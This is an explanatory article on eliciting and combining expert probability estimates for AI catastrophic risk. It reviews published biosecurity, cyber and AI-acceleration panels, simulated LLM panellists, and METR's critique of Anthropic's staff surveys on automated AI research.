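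Cooke and Clemen also disagreed about how to score experts. Cooke describes two forecasters who give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. It rains on 5 per cent of the days when the first says 5 per cent, on 15 per cent of the days when the first says 15 per cent, and so on. With the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50 per cent and always rains when it is above. A common scoring rule gives the second forecaster a better score, and Cooke objects that this person's probabilities are wildly inaccurate. But anyone who noticed the pattern could use the second person's forecasts to predict rain perfectly. An organisation that weights its experts therefore needs to disclose which kind of performance it rewarded.

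Seed questions can also be too similar. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines a panel on political violence with 21 seed questions, eight of them about the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide rise in attacks would have made an expert wrong on many questions at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones, though the figure ranges from 8 to 15 under other assumptions. Cooke's method gave one expert 98.2 per cent of the weight. Calleo's correction lowered that to 85 per cent but didn't change the conclusion that the panel as a whole was poorly calibrated.

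In simulations, related questions caused up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts to fail the method's test, which only 5 per cent should fail. Calleo also reanalysed 45 published studies and found that modest dependence between seed questions would shift more than 5 per cent of the total weight in 29 to 44 per cent of those studies. In the five-expert example, a shift of that size could easily move the fifth expert's weight past the 6.7 per cent that blocks the release.

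An AI company's seed questions could have the same problem as the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, where a single surprise may explain all the results. Calleo recommends reporting the effective number of seed questions alongside the actual number.

Testing experts is still worthwhile. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Performance weights have a modest advantage when the seed questions closely resemble the real one. Nobody has comparable seed questions for an AI catastrophe, so equal weights are the safer default there, with any performance-weighted result shown alongside the equal-weighted one.

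### Whether to combine the answers at all

Granger Morgan, a reviewer of the American particle study, would usually leave experts' answers separate. In a 2014 talk based partly on *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, he advised organisers to show the range of expert judgment. He argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that if experts have very different models of how something works, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view.

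Suppose four of the five experts think the main obstacle to building a weapon is practical laboratory skill, which the AI model can't supply, while the fifth thinks it is planning, which the AI model can supply. Comparing the experts' estimates and causal models side by side shows the company what to investigate. For example, it could test whether novices can carry out the laboratory work with the AI model's help. The company couldn't tell from a figure of 2.28 per cent alone that this test would be useful.

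Morgan's firmest advice is that organisers should never combine experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model. Even if the model only multiplies its inputs, combining them first can distort the result. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempted attacks a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while another expects 10 attempts with a 10 per cent chance each. Both expect one successful attack. If the organisers average each input first, they get 505 attempts with a 5.05 per cent chance each, or about 25 successful attacks. Running the model separately for each expert avoids this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and similar work multiply many such steps, so a report should say whether the organisers combined the inputs or the final results.

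Panel selection also affects the combined answer. Morgan chooses experts to cover all the major views in a field, without trying to match how common each view is, so the number of panel members who hold a view reflects the organisers' choices. If the organisers added two people who agreed with the fifth expert, the median would rise from 0.3 to 1 per cent and the company could no longer release the model, even though the panel had heard no new argument.

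Combining experts' estimates helps a company reach a single decision about releasing a model when the experts disagree. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, on predicting how long patients will live, adds that a larger statistical model that uses experts' estimates often needs a single distribution as an input. Running every combination of experts and other assumptions can produce too many scenarios for a decision-maker to use. Groups also tend to do better than their average member, although *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that highly correlated opinions are unlikely to improve accuracy. For example, five specialists who rely on the same two experiments provide much less evidence than five who draw on independent sources.

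The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe also argued that policy making needs a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of their doubts about seed questions but rejected that argument. A policy needs a single decision, which is different from a single probability. A company could commit to releasing a model only if at least four of five experts put the risk below 1 per cent. In the example, only three do, so the company would hold the model back without calculating an average. This is still a rule for combining answers, and choosing four instead of three needs as much justification as choosing a mean.

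Combining the answers and showing them separately are compatible, and EFSA already asks for both when experts strongly disagree.

### Reporting the rule and the dissent

The most useful disclosure is each expert's individual answer, labelled with a code instead of a name. Anyone with the five probabilities can quickly calculate the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate a performance-weighted result, outsiders also need the weights, the cut-off, and each expert's answers to the seed questions, along with the true values.

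The organisers should state the rule they used and when they chose it. If they chose it after seeing the answers, they could have picked the median because it allowed the release. A dated protocol, lodged with someone outside the company before the first answer arrives, would rule this out. The protocol should also cover answers of zero, missing answers, and answers exactly at the limit, like the fourth expert's here. Cooke's method sets its cut-off after the seed answers are in, but this is less worrying because a formula determines the value. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might switch to equal weights when performance weights do badly on held-back questions, which is sensible if the organisers commit to the test in advance.

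Reporting the results under other rules shows how much the choice of rule mattered. For the five experts, the table above would be enough. If every rule had given a figure well below 1 per cent, readers would not need to worry about the choice. But the mean is above the limit and the other two results are below it, so the company should explain why it chose its rule. The median's robustness to outliers is a poor reason to use it when the outlier may be the only expert who has noticed the danger.

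A company can report dissent in a few numbers. Three of the five experts' answers are below the limit, one is on it and one is above it, and the highest is 1,000 times the lowest. When one expert at a time is left out, the mean ranges from 0.35 to 2.85 per cent, and it falls below the limit only when the fifth expert is removed. Cooke reports that users of his method routinely do a similar check, removing seed questions and experts one by one.

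Words are a bad substitute for these numbers. Morgan describes an exercise in which senior members of EPA's Science Advisory Board attached probabilities to terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude among members.

The experts who gave the highest and lowest answers should explain them, because an extremely low answer can affect the geometric mean of odds as much as a high one affects the mean. Each explanation should identify the step in the route to harm where the expert differs from the others, give the expert's estimate for that step, and cite the evidence. The organisers should report whether the rest of the panel saw the explanation before giving their final answers, and how they responded. A 10 per cent estimate that four colleagues examined and rebutted deserves less weight than one they never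 discussed, even though both affect the mean equally.

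## What published AI risk panels disclose

Several groups of outside researchers have asked panels for numerical estimates of AI risk, and they differ widely in how much of this information they publish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates made in 2025 by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. The panel also gave estimates under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The experts' median rose to 1.5 per cent under the assumption that AI matched the best team of specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments.

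### Conditional forecasts

The 1.5 per cent is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event $E$ if some condition $C$ holds. One person's answers should satisfy

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + \bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

An expert who gives a probability of 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent if the condition holds can't consistently think the condition is more than 20 per cent likely, because a fifth of 1.5 is already 0.3. Group medians don't have to be consistent in this way, since each may come from a different person. But an outsider with the individual answers could check whether any expert's answers contradicted each other.

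Most participants expected AI to meet the condition only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had met it by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The conditional forecast of 1.5 per cent may not be the experts' current estimate of the yearly risk, because they may have learned more than the fact that AI passed the test. An expert who expected this after 2030 has also learned that they misjudged the test or the speed of AI progress. Their estimate would now be below 1.5 per cent if they decided that the test was easier than it looked and is a poor measure of danger, and above it if they decided that AI is improving faster in every relevant skill. Only asking them again would show which. A published conditional forecast should therefore include the date of the survey and the probability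 that each expert gave to the condition.

The experts also considered safeguards. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' protections and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This comparison is more useful to a policymaker than either figure alone, because the same people made both estimates on the same assumption about AI.

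The bars on the institute's charts are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the median, but readers can easily mistake them for the range of answers. A larger panel usually has a narrower interval even if its members disagree just as much. In a later survey by the institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, was in 2028. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference.

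### A forecast with a known answer

The same 77 people also predicted the result of an experiment in which Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. The novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
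|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Forecasters had earlier expected AI to take longer to pass a virology test than it did, but in this trial they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. If models with high test scores help real attackers less than experts assume, risk estimates that depend on those scores will be too high. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones may help beginners more.

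Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Their median estimate for the outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The answers also moved closer together, but the result may not explain all of the agreement, because participants had by then also seen one another's forecasts.

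### A bioterrorism model and its reviewers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of one narrow danger, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. In simplified form, the yearly probability is

$$P \approx E \sum_g A_g\, L_g\, (1-O_g)\, R_g$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, such as science graduates, and $L_g$ is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory. $O_g$ is the share whom authorities or other obstacles would stop, $R_g$ is the share who would try in a given year, and $E$ is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. A sixth parameter is the number of deaths.

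Righetti estimated a yearly probability of 0.15 per cent without AI help. The estimate rose to about 1 per cent (90 per cent range 0.15 to 13) if AI enabled a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make influenza virus and helped with planning attacks. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence if they had seen Righetti's figures first, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just read.

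The published parameters allow a rough check of the reported results. Multiplying the rounded values in Righetti's summary table gives about 0.17 per cent without AI help, which is close to the reported result, and about 2.4 per cent with it, which is more than twice the reported result. Righetti's results come from simulations that draw each parameter from a range, so the two methods don't have to agree. But the gap shows that readers need the full distributions as well as the best guesses to reproduce a risk model. Righetti also published an online calculator that lets readers change the assumptions.

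The chart of the reviewers' answers shows the medians of their 5th percentiles, central estimates and 95th percentiles. These medians show how unsure a typical reviewer was, but not how far the eleven reviewers disagreed.

### From nine experts to nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, models the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the study's nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. That model alone involved 450 sets of estimates per round. For the other eight, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

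The answers go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the ones that feed into it. The starting point is the hardest benchmark task that the AI can complete, $B$. The expected yearly damage is then

$$N \times F \times D \times \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $F$ is the number of attacks each makes in a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful attack and $s_i$ is success at step $i$. $N$, $F$ and $D$ can also change with $B$.

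To run the network, a computer picks one expert at random, with each equally likely to be chosen, then draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Each calculation uses only one expert's estimates, which avoids the distortion that Morgan warned about.

The researchers also ran the language model on the ransomware case to compare its estimates with those of the nine people. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When multiplied together, the human estimates implied an increase in risk that could be more than ten times as large as the model's did. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, but eight of the nine published results rely on the model, which gave the lower figures.

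In two of those eight models, the AI systems of the time appeared to make attackers less dangerous. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model's estimates, whose ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline data justified. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A chart comparing all nine models should at least mark the one that people estimated.

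### Language models as panellists

*Scalable Delphi* describes a more thorough test of simulated panels, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the first round of a rerun of the ransomware study, two personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, compared with 4.8 points for the same persona on two different language models. After the panellists received a summary of the group's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between language models was still 4.4.

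Five personas on one language model provide much less evidence than five independent opinions. A report that describes a panel as "a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and three others" omits the most important fact, the exact version of the language model behind all of them. The choice of model can change the estimates substantially. The median estimate of the number of ransomware groups active once AI could complete the hardest task was 27 with GPT-5.1, 175 with Opus 4.1 and 30 among the human experts.

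Unclear wording can lead most of a simulated panel to make the same mistake. The briefing for one question listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each language model multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. Clearer wording removed the problem.

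The second round made the error harder to see. The one Opus persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed that it was an outlier. The equivalent GPT persona kept its estimate and pointed out that the others had probably understood the question differently. The final Opus results therefore looked like a consensus around the wrong reading. Most of the evidence was in the language model's intermediate reasoning, not in the explanations attached to its answers.

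An organisation that uses simulated experts should publish the language model's version and training cutoff, the complete instructions and briefing, and the answers from every round. The first-round spread and the disagreement between language models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread, because feedback narrows the final spread. The organisation should also say how many times it ran the panel. The runs reported in *Scalable Delphi* cost about $530, out of roughly $1,200 for the whole project, including preliminary and discarded runs. At that price, a company could repeat a panel until it got an estimate it liked. If the company also made the language model, it should disclose that it used its own product to help assess the risk.

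*Scalable Delphi* tested simulated panels by giving them other AI systems' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking them to predict a missing score. The predictions correlated strongly with the true scores, at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two main language models. But this task is much easier than predicting what criminals will do, and the panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

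Agreement with human experts is not a firm standard either. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. GPT-5.1 would have looked almost as good as a human expert if the organisers had recruited only that panel, but poor if they had recruited only the other.

### Severity ratings from 272 experts

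The largest human panel is also the best documented. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study from MIT and the University of Queensland in late 2025, published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited participants through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. The other two routes have no response rate. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds.

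Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues averaged the results. In the scenario where organisations took no further measures against AI risks, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5 per cent.

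These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.3 per cent for an epidemic, because they describe a different kind of event. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A participant thinking of an expensive wave of cybercrime and one thinking of a pandemic could therefore give the same answer, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. During a pilot, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that each year, but this left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion outside any severity level.

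Two other choices may have affected the results. A mean gives the most worried participants more influence than a median does, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The organisers also filled in each participant's earlier answers at the start of a new round. This saves time, but someone who left an answer unchanged could have reconsidered and kept it or simply clicked past it.

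Caveats in a paper can be lost when its findings are summarised for the public. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. But the first headline finding on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years". The text underneath attributes this to the experts, but anyone who quotes only the headline will present the experts' opinion as fact.

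### Agreement and disagreement about faster AI research

In a small pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up about threefold before 2029. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If developers use twice the computing power and their algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. To count as a speedup, effective compute had to grow at least as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

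The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent, which removed most of the disagreement. This is the best use of a conditional forecast in any of these studies because it identifies a test whose result should bring the two groups closer together.

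This did not happen with forecasts of the consequences for society. The panel considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The written reasons partly explain the gap, because they show that the two groups interpreted the same condition differently. Most experts thought that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, while the superforecasters were divided on this.

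METR warns that some of its group results are fragile because participants' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. With only eight experts, replacing one could change the median considerably.

### How the studies compare

The table scores each study on the five things an outsider needs to know. "Full" means the published account gives enough to check that part, and "partial" means it leaves out something important. For the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry and colleagues, Righetti and METR, the scores apply to the public summary, which most readers will use. Their full write-ups give more detail.

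| Study | Panel composition | Question wording | Rounds | Dissent | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Partial: fields and degrees, no response rate | Partial: event and conditions, not the full questions | Not in summary | Not in summary: interval for the median only | Full: medians by group |
| Parry and colleagues | Partial: size of each group | Partial: event and conditions | Full: two surveys, with dropouts | Partial: middle half of answers, few reasons | Full: medians |
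| Righetti (reviewers) | Partial: size of each group | Partial: parameters and AI abilities | Not in summary | Partial: a typical reviewer's range | Full: medians |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Full: 43 approached, nine took part | Partial: one of nine models set out in full | Full: two for people, one for the language model | Full: individual estimates and reasons | Full: experts weighted equally |
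| Saeri and colleagues | Full: recruitment, entry criteria, dropouts | Full: definitions and scale | Full: three, with the feedback | Full: public data and reasons | Full: means |
| METR | Partial: qualifications, no response rate | Full: exact main question | Not in summary | Partial: results by group, some reasons | Full: medians by group |

All six panels disclose the rule they used to combine answers, which most of the medical studies did not. The summaries disclose dissent less well than anything else, often giving only a single median when answers differ a hundredfold. Saeri and colleagues score highest for disclosure but have one of the least precise definitions of the event. Their disclosure lets readers see that weakness, but it doesn't make the 21.5 per cent figure any easier to interpret.

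### Whether the numbers should inform policy

Critics object first that the evidence behind such numbers is too weak to support strong estimates. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews research on whether language models and AI-based biological tools make attacks more likely. It describes the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency.

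A more general objection is that a figure such as 0.3 per cent looks like a measurement, although a panel has no past AI catastrophes to count and can rely only on its members' judgment. A government that restricts a technology on that basis burdens millions of people because of the beliefs of a few dozen volunteers. Righetti also notes that experts in a neighbouring field, nuclear terrorism, have reached vastly different conclusions even with similar models.

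Supporters of numerical estimates reply that going without them is usually worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" increase in harm. If damage stays flat after a tenfold prediction, the forecasters have to revise their model. Numbers also let people compare AI with better-understood dangers and find the step at which they disagree. A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to allow or restrict an AI model, and so implicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable.

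The argument about proving forecasts wrong is convincing for harms that happen often, such as cybercrime, and for intermediate steps like the laboratory trial. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because five years without an epidemic would do little to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent. Such a period is 98.5 per cent likely at the lower risk and 92.7 per cent likely at the higher one.

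Panels agree more on how much AI would multiply a risk than on how large the risk is. The biology experts' median rose fivefold, Righetti's estimate about sevenfold and the reviewers' sixfold. In METR's pilot, the two groups' estimates of extreme events rose by similar proportions from very different starting points. These results are not fully independent, since the Forecasting Research Institute helped with all of them. The pattern is plausible, though, because people can agree that a tool would make an attack easier without agreeing on how many people want to carry one out.

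To apply a limit on added risk, however, a regulator needs an estimate of the baseline risk as well as a multiplier. The yearly estimates that Parry and colleagues collected included 0.005 per cent and 1 per cent, both within the middle half of the panel's answers. A fivefold increase would add 0.02 percentage points to the first and 4 points to the second, so a regulator that allowed an increase of 1 point would approve the model on the first estimate and block it on the second.

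A panel can therefore tell a regulator what informed people believe, how much they disagree and why, but not what the true risk is. This makes its estimates a poor basis for ruling that a model is just under a numerical limit. They are much more useful for choosing what to study next, such as whether newer models help novices in the laboratory or whether AI can complete a month-long research project, because panel members have already said how the answers would change their minds.

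## What one company's staff surveys disclosed, and what reviewers found

AI companies also use their own employees as a panel. Since at least September 2025, Anthropic has asked staff whether its newest models could do the work of an AI researcher. Such a model might help build its successor faster than anyone could test it or add safeguards. Employees are well placed to answer because they know the work and use the models before the public does. But their employer wants to release the model, and METR's 2025 trial with programmers suggests that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

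Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a small group of technical staff spend more than two hours testing it on their own research tasks. They took notes, kept transcripts and estimated how much more productive it made them. None of the seven researchers who answered believed it could completely automate a junior researcher's work. One reported a productivity gain of about 100 per cent and said the job was now mainly managing several AI agents.

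In November 2025, Anthropic published estimates from employees who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily. Hjalmar Wijk's summary of the system card, quoted by wunan in a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the median self-reported gain as a factor of two and the mean as more than three. For the mean to be that high, the upper half of the answers must have averaged more than four. Wijk suspected the estimates were inflated, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research.

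### The survey for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests were no longer conclusive. In that month's risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic used to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The test's designer had chosen that limit by judgment, so interpreting the score also depended on an expert's opinion.

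Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether there was a better than even chance that three months of work on the model's scaffolding (its tools and supporting software) could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as researchers. Part of some respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

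Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. They said that it could not manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Anthropic called these estimates more modest than those from earlier surveys of heavy users, although the median was the same as for Opus 4.5. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

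An outsider would learn from this account how many people took part, roughly what Anthropic asked them, and why they thought the model fell short. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in April 2026, shows that the panel was not unanimous, although an outsider reading the account would believe it was. METR had seen the questionnaire and summaries of what happened afterwards.

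The lowest answer on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 people first chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged only those five, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted that person among those who said no, because they were "clearly answering something different". METR considered this inaccurate. By its count, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

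### What 15 answers of "below 50 per cent" establish

Someone who thinks the chance is 1 per cent and someone who thinks it is 49 per cent would both tick "unlikely". The average of the 15 answers could therefore be anywhere from zero to just under 50 per cent. Since the sixteenth person could have given any probability at all, the average for the whole panel has the limits

$$0 \le \bar p < \frac{15 \times 0.5 + 1}{16} \approx 0.53$$

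The published result is thus consistent with the panel thinking, on average, that replacement was slightly more likely than not. The panel is very unlikely to have thought this, because the staff described serious weaknesses in the model. But the survey could not distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 40 per cent, and Anthropic used it to support the words "very low".

A small sample also says little about what other employees think. If nobody in a random sample of $n$ people says yes, the highest share of the whole staff that could plausibly say yes, at 95 per cent confidence, is

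$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For the seven people asked about Sonnet 4.5 this is 35 per cent, and for the 15 who answered about Opus 4.6 it is 18 per cent. In the first answers, 5 of 16 people didn't choose "unlikely", which gives a corresponding range of roughly 11 to 59 per cent. Anthropic did not draw these samples at random, so the true uncertainty is larger. The calculation also estimates only the share of employees who hold a given opinion, and most employees could be wrong.

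How much weight the survey deserves depends heavily on why the five changed their answers. Imagine that employees choose "unlikely" nine times in ten when a model really falls short and six times in ten when it doesn't. If their answers were independent, 15 answers of "unlikely" would favour the conclusion that the model falls short by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{15} \approx 438 \text{ to } 1$$

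The original answers, 11 of "unlikely" and five of something else, would give

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{11} \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.4}\right)^{5} \approx 0.084$$

which favours the opposite conclusion by about 12 to 1. The rates are invented and colleagues' opinions are never fully independent, so neither figure measures the real strength of the evidence. But if the five had simply misread the question, the final answers are the right ones to use, and if they gave way to a colleague who expected a different answer, the first ones are.

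METR rated the follow-up as a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it questioned. But even a neutral follow-up would have been lopsided, because nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 people to explain their answers.

### Wording and scope

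Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a stricter level of protection in Anthropic's safety framework, and the company told staff in bold at the top that their answers would be a main input in ruling ASL-4 in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead employees to understate what the model could do. Anthropic also asked staff about "modest" improvements to scaffolding but left out the word "modest" in its risk report. This slightly overstated the result, because a model that falls short with modest improvements might succeed with major ones.

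METR's broader objection was that asking only about replacement could miss a large acceleration of research. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. If those tasks took up 80 per cent of a team's time and AI reduced that to almost nothing, the team could work nearly five times as fast, as long as it had enough computing power. Every employee could still truthfully say that the model could not replace a researcher. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, in the same risk report, cover models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that automate it, so the survey covered only part of the danger.

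Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, assuming that AI would not automate fields such as weapons research sooner than AI research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence from several fields.

The table lists the main problems with METR's rating of each and the place where an outsider could have discovered it.

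| Problem | METR's rating | Where an outsider could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer covers everything below 50 per cent | Significant | Partly in the risk report, which mentions the 50 per cent limit |
| One missing answer counted as a no | Significant | Only in Anthropic's correspondence with METR |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant | Published research, including METR's trial |
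| Survey ignores acceleration without full automation | Significant | The risk report |
| Anthropic contacted only five people again | Minor | The system card, but not the risk report's account of the survey |
| Title and headings may influence answers | Minor | Only in the private questionnaire |
| "Modest" missing from the published question | Minor | Only in the private questionnaire |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | The risk report |

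A careful reader could have found about half of these problems without Anthropic's help. The missing answer is the most serious of the rest, because it made a published statement inaccurate. People outside the company know about it only because Anthropic answered METR's questions.

### METR's proposals and its verdict

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access each person had to the model and how long they had it. It suggested tracking other signs of faster progress, such as spending on the inputs to AI research and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

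These proposals work best together. If 15 people had chosen "below 1 per cent" and the sixteenth had still not answered, the panel's average could have been as high as 7 per cent, almost entirely because of the missing answer. Anthropic polled 130 staff in May 2026, about eight times as many as for Opus 4.6. If 130 randomly chosen people all say no, up to 2.3 per cent of the whole staff could plausibly disagree, compared with 18 per cent for the smaller sample. But a larger sample would not correct for a leading question, or for a tendency across the whole staff to overestimate or underestimate a model.

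Despite its criticism, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic's decision seems to have been right, but much of the evidence for it arrived after the model's release, so no one could have used that evidence to check the decision when Anthropic made it.

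METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version leaves out two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest". METR recommends reading the original. This is good practice, since a reader who saw only a corrected report and the updated review would not know that Anthropic had misreported its survey.

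### Productivity estimates and a check on them

In spring 2026, the figure about Claude Mythos Preview that drew the most attention was an estimate that the model made Anthropic's technical staff four times as productive. Anthropic wrote that it took the estimate seriously and that the estimate matched the company's own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the figure means and whether Anthropic as an institution believed it.

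Read literally, a fourfold productivity gain from AI would mean that Anthropic benefits as much as it would if every technical employee worked four times as fast, without tiring and without AI. That includes meetings and thinking as well as programming. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee might instead have meant that some tasks now take a quarter of the time, or that they produce four times as much code. If a survey doesn't define "productivity", its results will mix these answers together.

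Outsiders can check such estimates roughly against the amount of code that employees produce. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A note by METR (2026) converts an increase in code into an overall gain for researchers. In its simplest version the gain is

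$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain is a factor of 2.83. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The simple formula gives a factor of four only if researchers had been spending two-thirds of their time coding. If half of the new code is padding, $M$ is really 4 and the gain falls to 2. METR itself warns that AI may write wordier code than people do. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. Readers can still use the calculation to test the staff's answers, and they could test them better if Anthropic disclosed data on coding time and code quality.

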